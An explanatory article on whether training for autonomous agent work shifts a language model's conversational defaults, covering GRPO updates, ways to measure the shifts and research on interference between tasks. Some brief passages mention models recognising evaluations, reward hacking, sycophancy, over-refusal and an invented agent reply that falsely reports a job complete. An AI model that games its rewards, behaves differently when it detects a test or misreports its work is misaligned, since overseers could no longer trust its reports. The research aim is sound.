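# Does training for autonomous agent work change a model's conversational defaults?

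## What conversational defaults are, and what agent training rewards

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of writing. They then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. This second phase is called post-training, and much of it is now agent training, in which the model uses tools, such as a command line or a web search, to carry out tasks over many steps and is scored on the outcome.

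The same models also hold ordinary conversations. When someone asks why a basil plant is drooping, the model needs no tool, and nobody has told it how long or warm the answer should be, whether to use bullet points, or whether to ask a question first. Its conversational defaults are what it does without such instructions. There is little direct evidence on whether agent training changes these defaults, and any answer depends on how a model learns conversational and agentic behaviour.

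### From text predictor to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how a base model and a post-trained model continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

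Most of this training uses three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token, which teaches it the format of question and answer. Preference tuning works on whole responses. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Lambert credits preference tuning with the warm and engaging manner that people now expect from chatbots. The newest method, RL with verifiable rewards, replaces the second model with an automatic check, such as running a unit test or comparing the answer with a known one. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's manual, describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and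 verifiable rewards as teaching judgment against a program.

Agent training uses SFT and verifiable rewards, while a model's conversational manner comes mostly from SFT and preference tuning. Developers run these stages one after another on the same model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete eight-stage recipe from Amazon: SFT, then RL for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three agent stages (general tools, coding, search), and finally RLHF. Even in the SFT stage, agent transcripts supply about 46% of the examples and 34% of the tokens trained on, compared with 18% and 12% for general chat. The RL stages are ordered from the hardest reward to game to the easiest, so RLHF comes last because it targets open-ended quality, which has no hard check.

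### One GRPO update

Much of the RL in agent training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need a critic, the extra model that earlier methods used to estimate how good a response was likely to be.

Suppose the model gets one programming task and makes eight attempts. Two pass the tests and score 1; six fail and score 0. The group's average is 0.25 and its standard deviation about 0.43. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

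$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score. The passing attempts get about +1.73 and the failing ones about −0.58. The training program now adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, so that the tokens of the passing attempts become somewhat more probable and those of the failing attempts somewhat less. A clipping rule limits how much the update can gain by shifting any one token's probability, and the standard form adds a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. Then the cycle starts again with fresh attempts.

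If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, which is why developers such as Chang and colleagues filter out tasks that are too easy or too hard. More important for conversation, the advantage applies to the whole attempt. In *CriticSearch* (2025), which applies GRPO to a search agent, the update covers everything the model wrote (its reasoning, queries and final answer) but not the text the search engine returned. So if a passing attempt opened with a curt plan, ran the tests twice and closed with a bulleted summary, the update reinforces all three, even if only the testing helped.

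Over many tasks, RL should have little net effect on habits unrelated to success. Reflection found something close to this when training its open-weight model, Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), behaviours that score better than the alternatives become more common during RL, those that score worse become less common, and neutral ones stay near the frequency that SFT gave them. However, the way the objective is calculated can also shift behaviour unintentionally. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, recounts an earlier finding that the standard objective has a bias that can favour longer responses.

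### The habits that agent tasks reward

Agent training targets three habits in particular: verification, tool discipline and long-horizon autonomy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes tasks and scoring rules in enough detail to show what each habit involves.

Verification means checking a result before handing it over. In Reflection's competitive programming tasks, the model must submit a working program, and it sometimes has a command line to test it. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A model that first runs its code on a few inputs will catch some mistakes, so attempts that include checking should earn the reward more often. But the score depends only on the submitted program, not on whether the model checked it or whether a person could follow the model's explanation.

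Tool discipline means choosing the right tool, calling it correctly and leaving the others alone. Reflection's general tool-use tasks offer the model 62 tools on average, many of them for business work such as database operations or customer records. A task might ask the model to correct a customer's account. Automatic rules or a judge with a rubric then check whether the outcome meets every criterion, with no partial credit, so clumsy tool use can still earn full marks if the outcome is right. Reflection addressed clumsiness in the SFT examples instead, where a grader removed transcripts with useless or repeated calls or with raw tool output pasted into the answer.

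Long-horizon autonomy means completing a job without help. In one terminal task, the model must merge two branches of a code repository, resolve the conflicts so that the features of both survive, and leave a clean working directory with all tests passing. The median attempt in Reflection's agent training took about 12 minutes, and roughly one in fifty took more than an hour. A script checks the result, but not whether the model kept anyone informed along the way.

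Agent training can reward how a model communicates as well as the outcomes it reaches. Reflection penalized length, so the shorter of two equally correct solutions scored higher. In its web-search tasks, the grader read only the excerpt after the words "The answer is:" and gave zero to non-matching answers that were too long, to discourage hedging. In 59% of the general tool-use tasks, the model had to ask a simulated user for missing details, so agent training can also reward asking questions.

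One measurement suggests that answers change under this pressure. During Beam's agent RL, the model's final answers became much more predictable to the model itself (average negative log-likelihood per token fell from 0.25 to 0.06), while its reasoning became slightly less predictable. This measurement covers agent and reasoning tasks, and Reflection reports no such figure for chat.

### The defaults that could shift

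OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for model behaviour, defines defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when the user or developer has stated no preference. The assistant may adapt its tone and style to hints in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed. The original list of defaults, in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, included asking clarifying questions when necessary, expressing uncertainty, and being thorough but efficient.

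The table lists the six defaults that matter most here. For each one, the right-hand column gives a feature of Beam's agent scoring that could plausibly change it. These are hypotheses about training pressure, not findings about chat.

| Default | What it covers | Possible pressure from agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Length | How much the model writes for a casual question | A cost for every extra token |
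| Tone | Warmth, bluntness, formality | None from a test suite, so nothing maintains it |
| Formatting | Prose, or headings and lists | Fixed wrappers that let a program find the answer |
| Hedging | How openly the model expresses doubt | Zero reward for answers that offer alternatives |
| Asking back | Whether it seeks details before answering | Silence where no user can reply; questions where a simulated user can |
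| Refusing | Declining a request, or admitting ignorance | No reward without an answer |

Refusal is only partly a default. OpenAI treats some prohibitions as hard rules that no user can lift, so the part that could drift is how a model handles less clear-cut cases, where it might decline a harmless request or attempt an answer when "I don't know" would be better.

An illustration shows how several defaults can move at once while the content stays put. Someone writes that their basil has gone limp and asks what to do. A chat assistant might answer:

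> It's probably thirsty. Basil wilts fast when the soil dries out, and it usually perks up within a few hours of a good watering. You can check by pushing a finger into the soil first, because if it's already wet, more water will make things worse. Does the pot have holes in the bottom?

An agent reporting on a job might put it this way:

> Cause: underwatering (most likely). Root rot not excluded.
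> Action: test soil at 3 cm. If dry, water until it drains. If wet, stop watering and inspect roots.
> Verification: leaves upright within a few hours.
> Status: complete.

Both answers are made up for comparison. They give nearly the same advice, and a checker that looked only for the correct remedy would pass both. The second drops the friendly tone and the question about the pot, and it reports a job as complete when nobody has started it. Some people would prefer the second answer, and anyone may ask for that style. It counts as a changed default only if the model starts writing this way without being asked.

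### Four explanations for a change

Suppose a company releases a model with much better agent skills, and users complain that it has become curt in conversation. The complaint could have at least four explanations, which call for different remedies.

Interference means that weight changes made for agent work damaged something chat relied on. It depends on whether the two kinds of task pull the weights in conflicting directions. The damage need not resemble anything the training rewarded, and answers might just become less apt. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own pipeline, where the order of stages cannot protect earlier gains "because every later stage updates the same parameters".

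With spread, a rewarded habit appears in settings where training didn't reward it. Spread can therefore be recognized by habits that are out of place, such as status lines in advice about basil. A well-documented case comes from personality tuning rather than agent training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a fondness for goblin metaphors to the reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, goblin mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

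Chat can fall behind through neglect, when it receives too little training while other skills improve, even if nothing damages it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this explanation in January 2026 when users found GPT-5.2's prose unwieldy. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". His explanation was not based on an experiment.

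Even reliable benchmark scores may not be enough to distinguish neglect from interference. After its three agent stages, Rufus-Air had a win rate of 38.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. The RLHF stage raised it to 53.0%. GLM-4.5-Air, the official release built on the same base model, scored 60.3% in the same tests. Chang and colleagues give no creative-writing score from before the agent stages, so those stages may have made the model's writing worse, or it may have been weak all along from lack of practice.

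Changes to the product around a model can produce similar complaints without any training. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported that its quality had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the drop to three changes: a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights had not changed.

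These explanations can overlap, and one can hide another. When GPT-5.5 reached testing, it still had the habit of mentioning goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product telling the model to suppress it. A user of that product would have seen fewer goblins even though the habit was still in the weights.

### One set of weights for both uses

This wouldn't be much of a problem if chat and agent work ran on separate models, but developers have reasons to combine them. Altman expects future models to be mostly general-purpose, and thinks that even a model built for coding should write well. The two kinds of work also overlap, since an agent that helps a customer change a booking has to hold a conversation while it calls its tools.

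A combined model uses the same weights to answer the basil question and to choose the next shell command, and ordinary training reserves none of them for chat. Only the context differs: the system prompt, the list of available tools and the messages so far. A model can learn to treat these features as cues for different behavioural regimes, which are sets of behaviours that appear together in one kind of context. But a reward given only during agent work does not indicate how the model should behave elsewhere, and OpenAI concluded from the goblins that RL does not guarantee that a habit stays within the condition that produced it.

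Developers who want one model to have both an agent's manner and a conversational one therefore have to teach it the difference. Reflection did this for Beam by training separate agent and conversation teachers and merging them into one student. The alternatives are to separate the two manners through prompts and modes, or to use separate models.

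## How to tell whether training changed the defaults

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The simplest test for a change in defaults is to give the same everyday questions, without tools, to a checkpoint from just before agent training and one from just after, then compare the answers. If the later checkpoint is blunter or asks more needless questions, something in the training between the two affected chat. To attribute the change to agent training, the researcher also needs a control, which is a third checkpoint made by training the first one for just as long on something else.

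### The ideal experiment

Comparing checkpoints from before and after agent training rules out everything else that differs between two released models, such as a new base model or another round of preference tuning. Olmo 3, a model with public checkpoints and training data, allows something close to this. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared two versions that share a base model and all their post-training data, except that the newer one had about three more weeks of RL with verifiable rewards. That extra RL was not agent training as such. They measured how often the model's responses mention that it may be in a test, but the same design would work for conversational manner.

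Asking both checkpoints the same questions rules out changes in what users want as the cause of any difference in the answers. The questions should have little in common with agent tasks, because the developer may have intended to change how the model answers coding questions. Real messages work better than invented ones, since models can often recognize a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It answered yes for at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations, but for only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Their method keeps a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and has a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of the resulting transcripts as evaluations. Keeping the history fixed also stops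 a small difference between checkpoints from growing over several turns.

Researchers outside the labs can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat prompts and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in real use. For three recent models, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. They were far less accurate for faults connected with agent work, but that matters less for a study of plain chat.

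The system prompt, tool list and reasoning effort must match across the comparison, because each can change the answers while the weights stay the same. In the Claude Code episode, Anthropic tested the 100-word limit for several weeks without seeing a problem. It found the problem later, when it removed lines of the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Leaving out the tool list also removes a likely cue for agent behaviour. A researcher could then repeat the test with an irrelevant tool list to see whether it changes the model's manner.

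The control run tests whether any further training would have had the same effect. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes an experiment outside agent training in which a model learned to explain its own refusals while also training on FineWeb, a general collection of web pages. Its refusals shifted relative to both the starting model and a model trained without the web pages. If ordinary web text can shift refusals, a before-and-after comparison alone can't show that agent training caused a change.

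The control run should match the agent run in length, learning rate and, where possible, training method. The right training data depends on the question being tested. A control trained on math problems with verifiable rewards would show whether tools and long tasks have an effect beyond that of RL on checked answers. A control trained on chat would be harder to interpret because its conversation might improve. The gap between the two runs would then combine damage from agent training with the effect of chat training that the agent run didn't include.

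Ideally, the researcher would repeat both runs with different random seeds, since two runs of the same recipe produce different models. Cost makes this unlikely at full scale. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's RL campaign used about 10,500 GPUs over four weeks, and few companies would pay for that again to study conversational defaults. Smaller models make the experiment affordable, but they may not respond to training as large ones do.

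### Scoring the answers

A program can count words, bullet points, tables and question marks, and it gets the same numbers each time it runs on the same answers. But it can't tell whether a question was needless. OpenAI met a similar problem when it searched GPT-5.5's training data for odd creature words. Mentions of raccoons and pigeons turned out to be verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

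Human raters can make such judgments. Reflection's raters scored answers on a five-point scale for each of nine attributes and compared each answer with one from a reference model. The table condenses Reflection's definitions and matches each attribute to the nearest conversational default.

| Attribute | What raters look for | Nearest default |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Care with sensitive content, without refusing too much | Refusing |
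| Correctness | Accurate information and suitable confidence | Hedging |
| Constraint following | Compliance with explicit instructions | None, since defaults apply without instructions |
| Intent understanding | A correct reading of what the user wants | Asking back |
| Coverage | All relevant parts of the request, in enough depth | Length |
| Proactivity | Anticipating needs without overstepping | Asking back |
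| Focus | No tangents, filler or repetition | Length |
| Clarity | Logical order, without excessive formatting | Formatting |
| Tone | A manner that suits the context and isn't robotic, preachy or sycophantic | Tone |

Five people labelled each pair of answers, and Reflection averaged the labels from the three who agreed most. This makes the training target more consistent, but it discards some of the disagreement, which is useful for judging tone.

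Reflection collected fresh labels every two weeks, using 200 to 300 prompts and answers from its latest checkpoints. A model in training can learn to give answers that score well but aren't what people want, and new labels on its current answers are the main defence against this. Raters' overall preferences depended most on coverage when the checkpoints were weak, but as the checkpoints improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A before-and-after study should therefore have the same people rate both checkpoints in one batch, without knowing which is which. It should also report each attribute separately, because answers that cover more but have a colder tone could be preferred about as often as before.

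Human ratings are slow, so Reflection also built an automated arena with a language model as the judge. It revised the judge's instructions until the verdicts agreed with human labels better than the raters agreed with one another. The judge compares a candidate's answers to 455 open-ended prompts with those of six reference models, and the wins and losses determine the candidate's Elo rating, as in chess. Beam reached about 1,044, with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 fixed at 1,000. The arena predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, and it won 56.3% of those judged by human raters. The judge evidently matched human raters on the overall comparison between these two models, but it could still be poor at measuring tone or spotting needless questions.

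A judge model that prefers long answers is a particular problem here, because agent training may well shorten answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three favoured the longer answer, one favoured the shorter, and one was nearly neutral. Two researchers using different judges could therefore disagree about whether the same terse model had got worse. When Reflection trained Beam's conversation teacher, its reward model favoured long answers, so Reflection subtracted a penalty for length.

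Adjusting a judge's overall confidence does little to reduce length bias. In *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), one standard adjustment cut the calibration error related to length only from 22.5% to 19.8% on one dataset, though it cut the error related to answer order from 12.3% to 5.6%. A method designed to correct such biases cut the length error to 5.6%. A simpler precaution is to record length separately and test the judge on pairs of answers that differ mainly in length.

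### A worked example

Suppose a judge looks for needless clarifying questions, a habit that Reflection noticed in Beam's chat after some of its tool-use training. On 1,000 invented test prompts, the count rises from 40 before agent training to 70 after it:

| | Needless question after | None after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needless question before** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **None before** | 50 | 910 | 960 |
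| **Total** | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The two checkpoints behaved alike on 930 prompts (20 + 910), which give no clue to the direction of any change. If training made no difference, the other 70 should split about evenly between "only before" and "only after". They split 20 to 50. McNemar's test, a method from 1947, measures how surprising that is:

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(20-50)^2}{20+50} \approx 12.9$$

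Here $b$ is the number of prompts on which the model asked a needless question only before training, and $c$ is the number on which it did so only after. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a value this large about three times in 10,000. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to check whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged it.

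The rise is 3 percentage points. Its standard error also depends on the prompts where the checkpoints disagreed:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 + 0.05 - (0.05 - 0.02)^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0083$$

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 4.6 points. Ignoring that both checkpoints answered the same prompts would widen the interval to about 1.0 to 5.0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever practical, with a correction when questions come in related groups. Several turns from one conversation would need that correction.

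Reflection calculates its intervals with a paired bootstrap. A computer draws tasks at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two models on those tasks. It does this 10,000 times, always keeping both models' results on a task together, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. For the invented data, the result would be nearly the same as above, but the bootstrap can also handle ratings from 1 to 5 or averages across several benchmarks.

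Both methods allow for luck in the choice of prompts. Reflection acknowledges that its intervals leave out variation between training runs and systematic grading errors. The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the reference scores used to put benchmarks on a common scale.

The result doesn't yet show that agent training caused the change. Another agent run with a different seed might produce 45 needless questions instead of 70. The judge might also be more likely to mark a question as needless in a terse reply than in a friendly one. Most importantly, the example has no control run. If the control checkpoint asked needless questions on 65 prompts, the estimated effect of agent training would shrink from 3 points to half a point. The researcher should then apply McNemar's test to the agent and control checkpoints, which differ only in what they were trained on.

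It's also worth running the earlier checkpoint twice. Setting the temperature to zero should make a model's output repeatable, but Kübler and colleagues point out that rounding errors can still change an answer from one computer, or one batch of requests, to another. The two runs may therefore disagree on some prompts, but the disagreements should go about equally in both directions. If they don't, something is probably wrong with the test.

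### Looking for changes nobody predicted

In the worked example, someone already suspected needless questions. Model diffing is a family of methods that search for differences without starting from a suspicion. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had two models answer 1,000 WildChat prompts. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions. Each group became a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, which matters because a search through so many differences is bound to turn up some flukes.

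This method found an undocumented shift from conversational prose towards structured formatting between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method was also used on a small model trained on risky financial advice. Besides giving harmful advice, that model wrote answers averaging 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. This shows how far a default can move after narrow training, although the training wasn't for agent work. The method failed on a model that had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption almost never showed in its answers.

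Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for changes that don't show in its answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to possible next tokens in the same text. The tokens whose probability rises most can indicate the subject of the fine-tuning, even if the text is about something else. Other methods compare patterns of activity inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests, as a hypothetical, that such a comparison could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release.

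A model-diffing method sensitive enough to find small changes might also find changes that aren't there. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested for this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and correctly found no meaningful difference. Even a real internal difference may not come from the fine-tuning data, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses. Model diffing therefore needs a control run, just as a simple count of questions does.

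Researchers can also predict changes in behaviour from the training data. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, describes how the company Goodfire did this with preference data before a full training run. One prediction was that Olmo would become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills fish, which no ordinary test would have covered.

### Ranking the evidence

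Controlled ablations give the best evidence of cause because they change one part of training and keep the rest the same. In its work on Olmo, Goodfire traced a rise in compliance with harmful requests partly to individual preference examples, then ran ablations to test whether targeted changes to the data reduced the problem. That work concerned preference tuning, but researchers could apply the same approach to agent training by removing agent tasks from the training mixture. A less precise method is to compare the final model with one from an earlier stage of training. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares Gemini models that had only SFT with the production versions. This measures the combined effect of all later stages, so it can't isolate the effect of agent training.

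A developer's audit of its own training run is the next best evidence after an ablation. It is weaker because it examines a run that has already happened. In its goblin investigation, OpenAI singled out the Nerdy reward by comparing the reward's scores for answers to the same task with and without creature words, but it reports no matching run without the reward. Outsiders rarely have the records for such an audit.

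Comparing successive releases can show that behaviour changed, but gives much less evidence of why. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares released reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, and acknowledges that each model reflects a full post-training recipe. Behaviour can also change within a release. When Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, the median variation within one release was greater than the median change between neighbouring releases. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation.

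Users' reports are the weakest evidence of what caused a change, though they often come first. Complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar led OpenAI to check for verbal tics, including mentions of goblins. Anthropic at first struggled to tell Claude Code users' reports apart from normal variation in feedback. Its three product changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

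Developers can also learn from users who never complain. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had model judges search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was worsening. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, the assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, until the user told it to stop. The judges also detected known differences between releases, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone compared with GPT-4o, but the conversations did not contain enough information to identify which training stage was responsible.

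## Why training on one task can damage another

Interference happens when weight changes made for one task make a model worse at another. Most research on it concerns subjects such as math, code and general knowledge. This research shows how the damage can happen, but few of the experiments include conversation.

### When sharing weights helps and when it hurts

Sharing weights between tasks often helps. In *Multitask Learning* (1997), Rich Caruana trained one neural network on several related tasks at once, and it often did better on the main task than a network trained on that task alone. For example, a network that estimated the risk to pneumonia patients gave better estimates when he also trained it to predict lab results that doctors wouldn't yet have when a patient arrived.

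Training a language model on one task can also improve its performance on another. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight reasoning model, only on programming problems. The model's math score rose from 43.2 to 59.6.

Negative transfer is the opposite: training on task B lowers the score on task A. As a difference between scores,

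$$\text{NT}_A = S_A(\text{A alone}) - S_A(\text{A and B})$$

where $S_A$ is the score on task A, and a positive result means that B did harm. The same small model scored 66.8 in math after training on math alone, and 64.8 after joint training on math, code, question answering and creative writing. The other three subjects therefore cost it about 2 points, although some of that may be dilution, since math made up only a quarter of each batch.

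*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting as the average drop in accuracy, from before training to after, on tasks outside the training target. In chat, a model shows forgetting if it does worse after agent training than before, and negative transfer if it does worse than a model that never had agent training. A model can show negative transfer without forgetting anything if its chat would have kept improving with different training.

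Average scores can hide both losses and gains. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) count answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right, because remembering one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They also subtract the changes that guessing would produce. If a model guessed at random on yes-or-no questions both before and after training, on average 25% of its answers would go from right to wrong by chance.

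### The effect of one agent update on chat

Let $L_{chat}$ be the chat loss, a number that is lower when the model does better on a fixed set of conversations. Its gradient, $g_{chat}$, has one entry for each weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Agent training has its own loss and its own gradient, $g_{agent}$. In the simplest form of training, one agent step moves the weights by

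$$\delta = -\eta\, g_{agent}$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. For a small step, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in chat loss:

$$\Delta L_{chat} \approx g_{chat}\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_{chat}\,\delta$$

The matrix $H_{chat}$, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the chat loss curves in each direction. Substituting the agent step for $\delta$ gives

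$$\Delta L_{chat} \approx -\eta\, g_{chat}\cdot g_{agent} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{agent}^{\top} H_{chat}\, g_{agent}$$

The direction term, on the left, depends on the angle between the two gradients. If they point roughly the same way, the agent step also improves chat. If they point in opposing directions, it makes chat worse, and if they are at right angles, the term is zero. The curvature term does not involve the chat gradient, so it can raise the chat loss at any angle if the agent step moves the weights in a direction to which chat is sensitive.

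Take a model with only two weights, where $g_{chat} = (1, 0)$, $g_{agent} = (-0.5, 1)$, $\eta = 0.1$, and the chat loss has a curvature of 0 along the first weight and 20 along the second:

| Term | Calculation | Change in chat loss |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | −0.1 × (1 × −0.5 + 0 × 1) | +0.05 |
| Curvature | ½ × 0.1² × (0 × 0.5² + 20 × 1²) | +0.10 |
| Total | | +0.15 |

If $g_{agent}$ is instead $(0, 1)$, it is orthogonal to the chat gradient, so the direction term is zero. The curvature term still adds 0.10, so two thirds of the damage remains even though the gradients no longer conflict.

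A model that has just finished chat training may be close to this second case. Training has brought its chat loss near a minimum, where the gradient is small, so the direction term for an agent step is small too. But the loss may curve sharply upward in some directions, and an agent step in one of them would raise it. The curvature term also grows faster than the direction term. After ten identical steps, the direction term would be ten times as large and the curvature term a hundred times as large, if the approximation held that far.

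Ding and colleagues prove an exact version of the formula for any change in the weights. It replaces the curvature at the starting point with a weighted average of the curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Their version also covers the optimizers developers normally use, which rescale the gradient for each weight and so step in a somewhat different direction.

The formula predicts loss, which is only partly related to conversational defaults. If the chat loss measures only whether advice is correct, a model could become curt without that loss changing.

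### Whether orthogonal gradients prevent damage

If only the direction term mattered, tasks with orthogonal gradients could share a model safely. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, come close to this conclusion for RL. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on math, science, logic and code, one subject after another, once with SFT and once with GRPO:

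| Accuracy (%) | Math | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| **After SFT on all four in turn** | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| **After RL on all four in turn** | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

The paper reports that SFT lowered scores by an average of 23.1% from their starting values. Most of that drop came from logic, which fell by 71%, while the other subjects fell by 5% to 11%. The contrast with RL was similar when the model trained on one subject at a time. Out of 12 scores per method in subjects the model hadn't trained on, SFT lowered nine and RL lowered one, by 0.4 points.

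Zhu and colleagues then compared the weight changes from different subjects using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. It averaged about 0.00001 for RL and ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 1 for SFT. They explain this gap partly by how GRPO calculates advantages. Within a group of attempts, the advantages add up to zero, so whatever the attempts have in common cancels out and only their differences shape the update. From this they derive an upper limit on the dot product of two tasks' gradients. For SFT the limit depends on the full size of the gradients, while for RL it depends only on how much attempts at the same prompt differ.

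That limit applies only to the direction term. Ding and colleagues show what can happen despite it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with GRPO on four subjects in turn, then gave it a short refresh on math alone:

| Score | Start | After code | After math | After question answering | After creative writing | After math refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Math** | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 | 66.04 |
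| **Code** | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 | 51.05 |
| **Question answering** | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 | 62.49 |
| **Creative writing** | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 | 85.96 |

The math score fell 8.8 points over the question-answering and writing stages. Yet the cosine similarity between the math and question-answering gradients stayed near zero throughout a separate run that mixed all four subjects. One weakness of this comparison is that the gradients don't come from the sequential run in which math fell.

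Training on math and training on question answering mostly changed different neurons, but the model used many of the same neurons for both. For each pair of subjects, Ding and colleagues took the 10% of neurons that training on each subject had changed most, then divided the number in both groups by the number in either. This overlap was below 0.19 for every pair. Among the neurons most active while the model worked, the overlap was 0.52 between math and question answering, and 0.26 to 0.30 between creative writing and the other subjects. Training on question answering could therefore change a fairly small set of neurons and still affect math, because the model relied on those neurons for math too.

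Two repairs support this account. The short refresh restored nearly all of the lost math, raising the score from 57.66 to 66.04, and lowered creative writing by about half a point. This fast recovery suggests the skill was still mostly intact. In the other repair, which involved no training, Ding and colleagues restored the earlier values of neurons that were active in both subjects, that the question-answering stage had changed a lot, and that the two subjects had pushed in opposite directions. Resetting about 1.3% of the model recovered 20.4% of the math lost in the question-answering stage, while a random reset of the same size made math slightly worse. A larger reset of 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57.4% of the loss, raising math from 59.90 to 63.68 and lowering question answering by only 0.13 points.

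The evidence that curvature caused the damage is weaker. Just after math training, the math loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply in the direction of the larger reset as in comparable random directions, but by the end of question-answering training, the curvature in that direction had turned negative. The exact formula uses the average curvature along the whole path, which the experiment didn't measure. Each result also comes from a single training run, although a model from another family showed a smaller drop and a similar recovery.

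The two papers' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. In the sequence that damaged math, code lost only about 2 points and question answering lost nothing, so most pairs of subjects were compatible. Zhu and colleagues also found some interference when they trained a separate copy of a model on each subject and added the weight changes together. The combined RL models kept 94% to 95% of the specialists' performance, far more than the 65% to 67% for SFT but less than perfectly independent changes should give.

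Orthogonal gradients therefore rule out only one source of damage. RL's small updates may protect old skills more than orthogonality does. In the first experiments by Zhu and colleagues, SFT's weight changes were about 250 times as long as RL's. The curvature term depends on the square of that length, so at equal curvature SFT's term would be about 60,000 times as large as RL's.

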